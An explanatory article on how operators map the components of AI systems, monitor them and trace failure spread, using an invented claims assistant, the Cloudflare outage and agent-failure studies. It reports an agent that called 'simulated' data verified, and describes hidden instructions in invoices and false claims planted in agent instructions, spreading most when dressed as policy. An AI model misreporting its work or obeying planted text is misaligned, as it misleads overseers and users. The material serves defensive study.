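# How operators of AI systems keep track of connected components and the effects of their failure

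## What an operator needs to know about an AI system

An AI system in use is usually a chain of programs, data stores, outside services and people that includes one or more models. A fault in one part often shows up as odd results in another. Operators therefore need to know which parts the system has, how those parts depend on one another, what the system is doing now, and what would happen if a part stopped working or started giving wrong results. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this knowledge situation awareness. The idea comes from aviation and has since spread to power plants, hospitals and other places where people monitor complex, changing systems.

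### The parts besides the model

Engineers call a chain of this sort a compound AI system. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, says the term first appeared in a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group, which had noticed that better results came increasingly from combining a large language model (LLM) with other components rather than from the model alone. The survey does not count further training of a model as building a compound system, because training changes the model without adding other components.

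*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a definition closer to an operator's daily work. It defines a compound system as a combination of AI models, algorithms and tools. The models predict, generate or classify. The algorithms follow fixed rules to dispatch requests, check outputs and combine results. The tools include databases, search indices and programs that run code. Explicit control logic connects these components and determines which one processes a given input and what context it receives.

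Some parts of an AI system are easy to overlook because they look like settings. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists prompt templates (the standing text that surrounds each request to a model), routing policies that pick which model handles a request, and sampling parameters that control how the model generates text. An operator can change what the system does by editing one sentence of a template, without changing any model or code.

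These definitions cover only software, which is too narrow for an operator, because a clerk who approves payments can also make mistakes. A component is therefore any part whose failure can change the system's results, whether it is a model, a data store, a tool, an outside service or a human check.

### An example: the insurance-claims assistant

An invented example will help. An insurer runs an assistant that handles 20,000 claims a day, or about 14 a minute around the clock. It has eight parts:

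- The gateway is the entrance. It checks who the customer is, rejects incomplete forms and gives each claim a number.
- The orchestrating program is ordinary code that calls the other parts in order and carries results from one to the next.
- The embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
- The document index holds the insurer's policy wordings, cut into passages, each with its own list of numbers from the embedding model. Given a new list, it returns the passages that come closest.
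- The language model reads the claim and the passages and writes a structured summary. An outside supplier hosts it, and the insurer reaches it over the internet.
- The eligibility-rule service applies the insurer's fixed rules, such as whether the policy was in force and how much the customer must bear.
- The payment tool sends money.
- The human review queue holds the claims that a person has to decide, about 1,000 a day.

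Suppose a washing-machine hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The customer files a claim for $1,400, with a short description and an invoice. The gateway accepts the claim and passes it to the orchestrating program, which sends the description to the embedding model and uses the resulting numbers to search the document index. The index returns a clause that covers sudden escapes of water and another that excludes slow leaks. The orchestrating program puts the claim and both clauses into a prompt template and sends the resulting prompt to the language model, which returns a summary: sudden escape of water, covered, $1,400.

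The eligibility-rule service takes the cause and the amount from that summary, confirms that the policy was in force and subtracts the customer's $200 share. Since $1,200 is below the insurer's $2,000 limit for automatic payment, the orchestrating program calls the payment tool, and the money goes out without any employee of the insurer having looked at the claim. If the amount had been above the limit, or the summary had marked the cause as unclear, the claim would have gone to the review queue.

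### Operators and situation awareness

An operator is a person or team responsible for running an AI system and for stepping in when it malfunctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this role from others by authority. Administrators may manage, modify and repair a system, users receive its service, and providers deliver services to it. At the insurer, the engineers on call and the manager who can halt payments are operators, and the customer is a user. The supplier of the language model is a provider, whose engineers operate the model but do not control the rest of the assistant. The reviewers are a component of the system and become operators only if the insurer lets them stop it.

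In 1995, Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, gave the most widely used definition of situation awareness. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) quotes the definition, which has three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the elements of her surroundings within some span of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

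A pilot perceives the situation by reading speed, height and weather from the instruments. A power-plant operator comprehends it by combining many readings into a picture of normal running, so that she can spot a deviation. A driver projects when she sees that two cars are about to collide. An engineer overseeing the claims assistant needs to go through the same three steps. She perceives that the review queue has doubled since noon. She comprehends this when she connects the longer queue with a change the supplier made to the language model that morning. She projects when she works out that at this rate the reviewers will be two days behind by Friday.

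Endsley distinguished situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of acquiring it, and from the decisions that follow. Good decision-makers go wrong when their understanding of the situation is false, but even people who understand it perfectly can still decide badly if their training was wrong.

There is a rival account. Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006 that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and machines, and that instruments hold some of it too. They have a point about large systems, where no single person can hold all the relevant information. For an operator's purposes, though, the account blurs a difference that matters: a warning that sits on a screen nobody reads is information in the building, and no one can act on it. Situation awareness here means the awareness of people. (In writing on AI safety, "situational awareness"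 also names a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is not meant here.)

Applied to an AI system, the three levels turn into three questions:

1. What is connected to what?
2. How is the system behaving now?
3. What will happen if a part fails?

The fit is loose. The second question is mostly about perception and the third about projection. The first provides the knowledge needed for comprehension, because an engineer who does not know what feeds a queue learns little from seeing it grow. Operators can also answer most of the first question in advance, since connections change when someone changes the system. To answer the second, they have to keep watching, within the limits of human attention, because behaviour can shift from one minute to the next.

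### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. They wanted their definitions to record a minimum consensus among specialists in dependable computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

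Suppose the insurer issues new policy wordings in January, in a new file format, and the job that loads documents into the index skips files in that format. The defect in the loading job is the fault, and it lies dormant until the first new file arrives. From then on the index lacks the new wordings, which is an error. The error does no harm as long as nobody claims under a new policy. When the washing-machine claim comes in under one, the index returns last year's clause and has therefore failed. If the assistant then pays the wrong amount, it has failed as well.

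Every component is itself a system with components, so how far down to look for the fault is partly a choice. In this scheme, the analysis stops at a component whose internals nobody can discern or nobody needs to. The hosted language model is such a component for the insurer, but for its supplier it is a large system with its own faults.

Deciding whether a failure has happened can also take judgement. A service may meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. This happens very often with language models, since few insurers could write down in full what makes a summary of a claim correct.

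Avižienis and colleagues call any period of incorrect service an outage, whether the system gives wrong results or none. Most people use the word more narrowly, for a period when a service gives no usable response at all, and the narrower sense is the useful one here because it leaves room for a contrast with silent failure. In a silent failure a component keeps responding normally but its output is wrong. (The 2004 vocabulary is a trap on this point. There "silent failure" means that a component delivers nothing whatever, and the closest match to the present sense is an "unsignaled" failure of content.)

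If the supplier's servers go down, requests time out and the insurer's engineers hear about it within minutes, but the stale clause sets off no alarm. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a small-scale example of the same problem. An agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools) queries a catalogue for the number of samples that match two conditions. The reply is well formed and carries the web's standard code for success, but the number is wrong. In the paper's tests of such faults, an agent without safeguards gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. That rate covers only cases in which the fault is present, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how often such faults occur.

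*FailureAtlas* (2026), which catalogues failures in services that connect applications to several model suppliers, explains why ordinary monitoring misses these cases. Web software checks that a message arrived in the right form, so if an intermediary program drops a crucial user message and the model gives a fluent but wrong answer, the web layer records a success. The paper also argues that such silent failures are the most dangerous sort in these systems. Its catalogue is deliberately small, with two silent entries, so this claim rests more on reasoning about architecture than on any count.

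There is one count of how silent failures are caught, and it covers a single system. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant program that ran about 40 scheduled jobs with models from eight suppliers. The program was hardly neglected, since it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Yet people who looked at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. One program is weak evidence for a percentage, and the total excludes failures that nobody noticed.

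### Monitoring and observability

O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, written by Google's reliability engineers, defines monitoring as collecting, processing, aggregating and displaying data about a system in real time. This data is telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits about itself. At the insurer, a chart of claims per minute with an alarm for sudden drops would be monitoring.

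Observability is a property of the system being watched. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tools for producing telemetry, describes it as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. A system is observable if its telemetry already contains what someone needs to explain a problem that no one foresaw. The chart shows that payments fell at three o'clock. To find out why they fell only for customers with new policies, an engineer needs records that link each claim to the passages the index returned for it, which the system must already have emitted.

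The same primer gives the example of a web shop that is available 100% of the time but still unreliable, because clicking to add black shoes to the cart does not always add them.

### Six categories of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report, is the broadest recent survey of how people monitor AI systems in use. It was written at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST issued it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring more broadly than Google does, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including evaluation and information gathering. "Post-deployment" means the period after a system enters at least partial operation. The definition covers measurement of the system and the components that interact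 with it directly, but not, for instance, of economic trends.

Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models that sorted the abstracts. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The literature grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The study is a good record of what practitioners found difficult in the spring of 2025, but it does not measure how common those difficulties are, and its cut-off is early for systems built around agents.

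The table gives the six categories, with an illustration for each from the claims assistant and the question it mainly helps to answer.

| Category | What it measures | In the claims assistant | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How often summaries agree with a reviewer's reading | Behaviour now |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times of the hosted language model | Behaviour now |
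| Human factors | The quality and transparency of dealings between people and the system | How often reviewers overturn a recommendation | Behaviour now |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Invoices with hidden instructions to the model | Behaviour now, and what a failure could lead to |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refused customers receive the reasons the law requires | What a failure could lead to |
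| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream, including on human flourishing | Whether refusals fall mostly on one group of customers | What a failure could lead to |

Functionality and operational monitoring matter most for the second question. Operational monitoring would detect the supplier's outage at once but miss the stale clause, which only functionality monitoring could reveal. Operational monitoring was also among the less discussed categories, both at the workshops and in the papers. Monitoring compliance and large-scale impacts is of limited help with the third question. An operator can use it to learn which harms to look for, but it records harm as it happens or afterwards, and answering the question requires a forecast.

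It remained unclear who should do all this. Workshop attendees raised the question and also asked who is responsible for resolving incidents. The insurer's engineers might assume that the supplier checks the quality of the summaries, while the supplier, which lacks the information to judge a claim, might check only that its servers respond.

None of the six categories covers the first question. Rao and colleagues come closest in their list of difficulties, where attendees complain that logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure and that they cannot see what third-party applications do with their data. The categories omit the question because monitoring is defined as measurement, and a map of connections is not a measurement. But the insurer could watch all six categories closely and still not know that the same embedding model serves both the document index and every incoming claim.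 Replacing the model for only one of them would spoil the search for passages on all 20,000 claims a day.

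## Listing the components and their dependencies

Operators usually map the connections between components by drawing a dependency graph. Each component is a point, with an arrow to every other component it needs in order to work correctly. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published in July 2026, defines a dependency in nearly the same way, as a component that another one needs in order to operate.

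An operator can follow the graph's arrows forwards from a component to find everything it needs, or backwards to find everything its failure could harm.

### The claims assistant as a graph

In the claims assistant, every component except the gateway depends on the orchestrating program, which hands it its work. The orchestrating program depends on the gateway for complete, numbered claims. The other arrows fit on two lines:

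```
payment tool → eligibility-rule service → language model → document index → embedding model
human review queue → document index
```

The payment tool needs the right sum from the eligibility-rule service, which needs the cause and the amount from the language model's summary. The model needs the right clauses from the index, and the index needs the embedding model, both for its stored passages and for each search. Under the insurer's procedure, reviewers read the customer's own form, the invoice and the clauses from the index, so the queue needs the index but not the language model. (The model's summaries do affect how many claims reach the queue. Reviewers can still judge a claim correctly, however it got there.)

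Information flows in the opposite direction to these arrows, from the embedding model towards the payment tool. In some diagrams the arrows show the flow of information instead, so it helps to check the convention before reading one.

To find every component that a failure of the hosted language model could affect, an engineer lists the model and adds every component that depends directly on it. She then adds every component that depends directly on one already listed, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds the eligibility-rule service, the second adds the payment tool, and the third adds nothing. In symbols, let E be the set of dependency arrows, with (a, b) in E when a depends directly on b. The components that a failure of c can affect form the smallest set R such that c is in R, and a is in R whenever b is in R and (a, b) is in E.

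The same procedure gives a longer list for the embedding model: the index, the language model, the review queue, the eligibility-rule service and the payment tool. An engineer ranking the components by how much attention they get would probably have put the language model first. Being on the list means only that harm is possible, and its likelihood and severity have to be assessed separately.

The graph above omits arrows from the orchestrating program to the components it calls. This is a judgement call, since the program waits for their replies, but the graph treats it as working properly as long as it delivers what it receives. The components already depend on the program, so if the arrows were added, a failure in any one component would appear to affect everything except the gateway, and the graph would be useless for tracing failures.

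### Building the map

Engineers start by compiling a declared inventory from existing records, namely source code, configuration files, supplier contracts, and the list of credentials that let one program call another. The inventory lists each component's version, its owner or supplier, and the other components it needs. The insurer's inventory should also include the prompt template and the job that loads policy wordings into the index, because either can change the assistant's results and the eight-part description of the assistant omits both.

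Programs built around agents are harder to read in this way. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if a policy check approves. The developer declares the tools and the second agent as settings of the first, using the shorthand of an agent framework (a library of ready-made parts for building agents), so a program that looks for ordinary function calls misses the connections. The paper's analysis tool, also called AgentFlow, translates the shorthand of five frameworks into a common graph. Three sets of links show which parts belong together, which part can start which, and where information can flow. Since the model chooses its tools while the program runs, the graph contains every connection that the program permits, whether or not the agent ever uses it.

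Data needs its own record, called data lineage, of where each dataset came from, what people or programs did to it, and what uses it now. For the document index, the lineage starts with a folder of policy wordings. The loading job cut each wording into passages, a particular version of the embedding model turned each passage into numbers, and the index now supplies the passages to the language model and the reviewers. An engineer can use this record to trace a suspicious clause back to its source file, or to find everyone who relies on a faulty file. The record would also have exposed the defect in January's loading job, because it would have listed the new wordings without any passages. A simple count would have found the gap before anyone claimed under a new policy.

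The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks for a similar record in its guidance on AI inventories. The record includes a dataset's origin, how it was collected, processed and labelled, and whether it derives largely from another dataset. The examples concern data for training and evaluating models. Operators need to keep the same record for data that the model reads while in use, which changes more often.

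Code and lineage records miss connections that nobody wrote down, so engineers also look at live traffic. They use network logs, suppliers' invoices and traces (records of single requests as they pass through the system) to see which programs actually call which others. For example, suppose an insurer expects one request to the language model for each of its 20,000 daily claims, but the supplier's invoice shows about 21,000 requests a day. The other 1,000 or so are coming from something else that uses the model.

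Traffic records also miss some dependencies. In the insurer's design, the orchestrating program calls six components that never call one another, so a map drawn from traffic alone would show only the links between that program and each component. A wrong summary from the language model leads directly to a wrong payment, but the map would not show that the eligibility-rule service depends on the model, because the summary passes through the orchestrating program. Traffic from an ordinary week would also not show a backup supplier that the insurer uses only in an outage.

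The last step is reconciliation, in which engineers compare the declared connections with the observed ones and explain every difference.

| Declared | Observed | Example | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The orchestrating program calls the language model | Keep the arrow and note the date |
| Yes | No | A backup model supplier | Find out whether the connection is dead or only rare, and test it |
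| No | Yes | About 1,000 unexplained requests a day to the language model | Find the caller and its owner, and add the arrow |

Some connections are neither declared nor observed. If a reviewer pastes customers' letters into a chatbot on her own phone, the insurer won't discover this by comparing its records, but it might by asking her how she works.

### A hidden arrow

The 1,000 unexplained requests match the number of claims that go to human review each day. They come from the reviewers' screen. Last spring a developer added a short summary at the top of each claim to save the reviewers some reading, and he used the hosted model that the insurer was already paying for. Nobody updated the map. It needs one more arrow:

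```
human review queue → language model
```

Tracing backwards from the language model now leads to three components instead of two, and the insurer relied on the third to catch errors in the other two. Suppose a customer claims $9,000 for a floor that rotted under a slow leak, which the policy excludes. After an update by the supplier, the model has started to describe such leaks as sudden escapes of water. The eligibility-rule service accepts that cause, and the claim goes to review because of its amount. The reviewer reads a summary from the same model, which also describes a sudden escape of water, and approves the claim. The rule service and the reviewer have both checked the claim, but both relied on the model's reading of it.

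The supplier's update is a common cause, a single event that makes several seemingly independent components fail together. The reviewers may still catch some of the errors, because they can open the customer's form with one click. How much the update weakens their check depends on how often they open the form. Estimating this effect requires joint probabilities, which the graph does not provide.

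*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, named the general problem "undeclared consumers" and listed it among the risks that make machine-learning systems costly to maintain. An undeclared consumer is a system, such as the reviewers' screen, that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. The model's owners may test a change against the uses they know about and break one they don't.

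A second risk is entanglement, for which the usual slogan is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes all its inputs, so changing one can change the effect of the others. If engineers remove one input and retrain the model, it may rely more on another that used to matter little.

Both problems can arise in more ways with agents. An ordinary program becomes a consumer when a developer writes a connection, but an agent can become one while it runs, by reading a file or a shared memory that another agent has filled. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the two agents share a store of past conversation, so information can pass between them without either calling the other. Entanglement occurs in the prompt, because the standing template, the clauses and the customer's description all reach the model as one text. A new sentence about spotting fraud may therefore change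 how the model reads an honest claim about a burst hose. An arrow from the model to its template shows that the model depends on the template, but not which claims a new sentence will affect.

### What an AI bill of materials records

Suppliers can provide much of the declared inventory in a bill of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA reasoned in 2023 that AI is software, so models and their dependencies, including data, belong in the same list.

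CISA names two widely used formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX. International standards bodies have published both, and people as well as programs can read them. Both have begun to include fields for AI. A CycloneDX file for a model lists the model as a component, with its licence, documentation and links to outside material, so a program that already reads software inventories can read this one too.

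For every component, CISA's 2026 guidance calls for a name, a version, a producer, identifiers, a licence, the dependencies on other components and a hash, which is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. The 2021 version called for only top-level dependencies, while the new one covers all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. Whoever compiles the list must also state whether a missing item is unknown or withheld. An operator can then avoid asking again for information the supplier doesn't have, and try to obtain withheld information through a contract.

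CISA's guidance covers AI software but adds no special fields for it, and refers readers to the list that the G7 agencies published in May 2026. The list is voluntary and groups its elements into seven clusters: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful element for drawing a graph is "system data flow", which describes how information moves between components, including its source and destination, and names the outside services the system uses. The model cluster also includes lineage, such as the earlier model that a developer trained further to make this one. If someone finds a defect in the earlier model, an operator with that entry knows to check the later one.

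### What it leaves out

An insurer that filled in every element of both lists would still have gaps in its inventory, the first of which is the prompt. The G7 list has no element for prompts, and CISA lets an SBOM exclude files that are not code. An operator's bill of materials may therefore be complete by the official standard but omit the text that most directly influences what the model writes.

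Permissions are another gap. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) notes that a software inventory can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent may email an outsider without approval. The paper proposes an additional document that records, among other things, what each tool may do, how autonomously the agent acts, what it remembers, which credentials it holds and where a person must give approval. Dutta and Moharir score their format at 14 of 16 items, against 1 for ordinary software inventories and 1.5 for AI inventories. They chose the items themselves, so their format's high score was to be expected. The low scores of the others are more informative, and the G7 agencies have confirmed part of the gap. The agencies considered an element for a system's autonomy and agreed that it was relevant, but left it out, noting that governments may address autonomy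 in other ways, including safety requirements.

The insurer cannot compute a hash for a hosted model because it does not have the model file. CISA says to enter "unknown" in such cases. Without the hash, which would reveal a silent change, the supplier could replace the model under the same name and every entry in the insurer's inventory would stay the same. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that a new inventory for each change might overwhelm both sides. It suggests that suppliers could offer snapshots through a programming interface, but leaves the details to future work.

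A bill of materials can at best list the tools available to an agent, not the choices the agent makes while it runs. Even that list may change during operation, because some agents connect to outside tool servers, which can also add instructions to the text the model reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that records each server's version, hash and permissions, along with prompts and initial memories. The proposal is still a concept, with no ratified standard or working tool.

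### How complete existing inventories are

The largest count comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. From nearly 3 million models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source generator both to produce a CycloneDX file for each model and to score the file's completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and no file scored above 69. Even these scores are inflated, because 20 of the points are for structural fields, such as a serial number, that every file contained.

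Only 39% of the files named any dataset, so for most of these models the recorded lineage goes no further back than the model itself. A licence appeared in 73% of the files. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text, so the number of completed fields is not a good measure of an inventory's quality.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from the generator. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in all 97,940 files. It is unlikely that every publisher omitted this information, because many documentation pages on Hugging Face have a place for intended use. Erfan and colleagues concede that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their figures are best read as what an operator gets by running such a tool on a popular model today, which may be less than the publisher has disclosed.

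Those files describe single models. For whole programs built around agents, the missing information is mostly about connections. Wang and colleagues ran four inventory tools on 100 public projects. The longest inventory, from the firm Trusera's tool, had 3,615 entries but no links. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 links. Drako's found 971 components but none of the links between an agent and its model, prompts or tools. The researchers' own tool, AgentFlow, found 2,295 components and 1,008 links.

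The true total of links is unknown, and Wang and colleagues decided what would count as a link. A separate check gives some idea of how accurate AgentFlow's maps are. AgentFlow also searches for paths by which text in a prompt could reach a powerful tool, and two of the researchers examined 100 of its reports by hand. They judged 73 to be real risks. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 still followed a genuine path through the program and were wrong only about how dangerous the tool at the end was, so the path was genuine in 98 of the 100 reports. The researchers also examined 100 agents with powerful tools for which AgentFlow had reported nothing, and found nine risks that it had missed, some of them because the program attached its tools while running.

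Both studies drew on public repositories, so they cannot include the models and agents that employees have connected inside a company without telling anyone. These are the components an operator would most like to know about.

### Keeping the map current

A map goes out of date as soon as the system changes. For ordinary software, CISA calls for a new inventory with every release, including releases that only update a component, and a revised one when the author finds an error. This rule works less well for AI systems, where many important changes happen outside releases. At the insurer, a claims manager edits a sentence of the prompt template, the supplier updates its model, a developer adds a feature to the reviewers' screen, and an administrator raises the limit for automatic payment. Only the new screen feature would normally go through the insurer's release process.

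Each kind of change therefore needs to appear in a record that someone already keeps. Templates and settings can be kept in the same version-control system as the code, which records who changed what and when. The loading job can log which files it read and which version of the embedding model it used. For the hosted model, the insurer can store the supplier's update notices and, if the supplier provides one, the version label that comes with each reply. A label is weaker evidence than a hash, because the insurer has to trust the supplier to change the label whenever the model changes.

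A program can then compare successive versions of the inventory and alert an engineer to the differences. Dutta and Moharir tested this on descriptions of 13 open-source agents. They made 33 artificial changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log, and their program identified the type of change every time. This was an easy test, because the program compared structured files that already contained the changes. In a real company, the program would detect a missing approval step only if the inventory recorded the removal. That is more likely when a program generates the inventory from the live configuration than when people fill it in by hand.

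Programs that use a component without declaring it don't appear in any of these records unless the insurer makes undeclared use difficult. For the language model, it can do this by giving every program its own credential and refusing requests without one. The developer who wanted summaries on the reviewers' screen would then have had to request a credential, and that request would have been the change record. But if he had borrowed the orchestrating program's credential, the invoice would still have been 1,000 requests too high. The engineers therefore need to repeat the comparison with live traffic on a schedule and note on each arrow the date they last confirmed it.

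## How a failure spreads from one component to others

A dependency graph shows which components a failure could reach, but not what passes between them or what would stop it. Failures spread in five main ways: a service becomes unavailable, extra work piles up, a component accepts a wrong output as correct, one event hits several components at once, or an error is saved in stored data and used later. A safeguard against one often does nothing against another. For example, a time limit on calls to the language model protects the claims assistant when the supplier's servers go down, but it doesn't catch a wrong summary that arrives in time.

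### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Failures spread by most of these routes on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, had its worst outage since 2019. The company published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

The outage began with a machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to score each request by whether it seems to come from a program rather than a person. The model needs a file that lists its input features. A database query rebuilds this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of more tables. The query did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. (According to the account,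 the file also doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit those numbers.) The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, had a limit of 200 features. It crashed when it loaded the larger file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic, but finding the cause took about two more hours. The engineers first noticed trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, and tried to restore it. They also suspected an attack, because the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and there had recently been a series of large attacks on the internet. The network was recovering and failing because the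 database change was still rolling out, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger. An older version of the file was in place everywhere by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### A missing service

A component that needs a response from another and gets none can wait, stop, or carry on without it. If it stops, the components that depend on it have the same three options. At Cloudflare, the proxy's failure took down Workers KV, which disrupted Access, a login service. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, also failed to load. The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, so most customers could not log in.

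This kind of spread stops when components can work without the failed service. At 13:05, engineers let Workers KV and Access bypass the failing proxy, and errors fell in everything that relied on them, well over an hour before anyone repaired the original fault. Cloudflare's email filter kept processing mail without a bypass, but it detected spam less accurately because it had lost one source of data about senders' reputations.

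Continuing after a component fails is dangerous when the result doesn't show that something is missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a public collection of failed agent runs. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, which ended the run. The surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25 runs, the collection's labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

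The claims assistant would have the same defect if the orchestrating program treated a claim as covered whenever the language model failed to reply. Sending such claims to human review is safer, but the reviewers handle only about 1,000 claims a day. A two-hour outage at 14 claims a minute would send them almost 1,700 more, so this fallback would prevent wrong payments but overload the review step.

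### Overload and repeated retries

One component can overload another by sending it too much work, even when every message is correct. Retries make the overload worse. Suppose the orchestrating program tries each failed request up to four times, and the software library it uses to reach the supplier also makes up to four attempts each time. One claim can then cause 16 requests. At 14 claims a minute, the insurer would send the supplier up to 224 requests a minute while the supplier's engineers were trying to restart the service. If many customers retry this way, the load may keep the service down after the original fault has gone.

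Cloudflare had a mild version of this problem. After engineers restored the file, retries and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. The company's debugging tools also attach extra information to every unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the network.

The usual remedies are a cap on retries, waits between retries that grow longer and vary at random so that callers don't all retry at once, and an entry point that refuses or queues excess work. Queueing suits the insurer, since few customers mind a two-hour wait on a claim. The payment tool must also recognise repeated requests, because if the money goes out but the confirmation is lost, a retry would pay the customer twice. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this is harder with agents, because the model writes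 each request afresh and a repeat may not match the original. The claim number from the gateway avoids the problem, as long as ordinary code rather than the model attaches it to the payment.

### A wrong output accepted as true

Wrong content can pass from one component to another in a valid form. At Cloudflare, an oversized file crashed the newer version of the proxy and caused an obvious outage. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but silently gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots turned away real visitors. To stop wrong content from spreading, a check needs independent evidence and the power to block what it rejects.

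In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single wrong claim spreads among agents. They tested groups of three or four agents, each group using one of six popular frameworks. They gave the first agent in each group standing instructions that contained a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it.

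| Arrangement | Framework | Agents that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent hands its work to the next | LangChain | 89.2% |
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Star, where a coordinator directs the others | LangGraph | 100% |
| Star | CrewAI | 100% |
| Mesh, where all agents share one conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
| Mesh | CAMEL | 100% |

Making one agent a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread. Where the error started mattered more. In further tests on the two star arrangements, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while an error planted in one of the other agents reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

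The main experiment behind these high percentages was a severe test, because developers write standing instructions for models to follow, and an agent that relies on a false statement there is partly working as intended. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message instead, it rarely corrupted the final result, except in MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. Presenting the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix raised the rate to between 76.7% and 100% in five of the frameworks, and to between 31.7% and 51.7% in CrewAI. Agents seem to accept an error much more readily when it looks official. In the claims assistant, the eligibility-rule service treats the language model's summary as authoritative, because it has no other source for the cause of the damage.

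### Feedback through stored data or memory

The claims assistant as described so far has no memory of past claims. Suppose the insurer adds one by saving approved summaries in the document index as examples for similar cases. The language model then describes a slow leak as a sudden escape of water, and the claim is approved. When the next customer reports a slow leak, the model receives that summary as an example, which makes the same mistake more likely. If the model repeats the mistake and the new summary is approved, the index gains another bad example. Repairing the model would not remove the stored summaries, which could continue to mislead it.

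The insurer could save only outcomes that a person has confirmed against the customer's own form. It also needs to extend the index's data lineage to these entries, so engineers can delete a bad entry and everything derived from it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for persistent errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. A language model, Claude, read each run in full and completed a 38-field form. In 74 runs, the agents kept a wrong belief or plan and reused it. In 68 runs, evidence contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

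In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median origin (the step where the failure began) lay 18% of the way through the run. The symptom (the step where it became visible) came a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the length of the run. The mean gap was 17.9 steps and the maximum 126. These gaps are long partly because the study places the symptom at the final wrong answer or the end of the run, although an attentive operator might have noticed something earlier.

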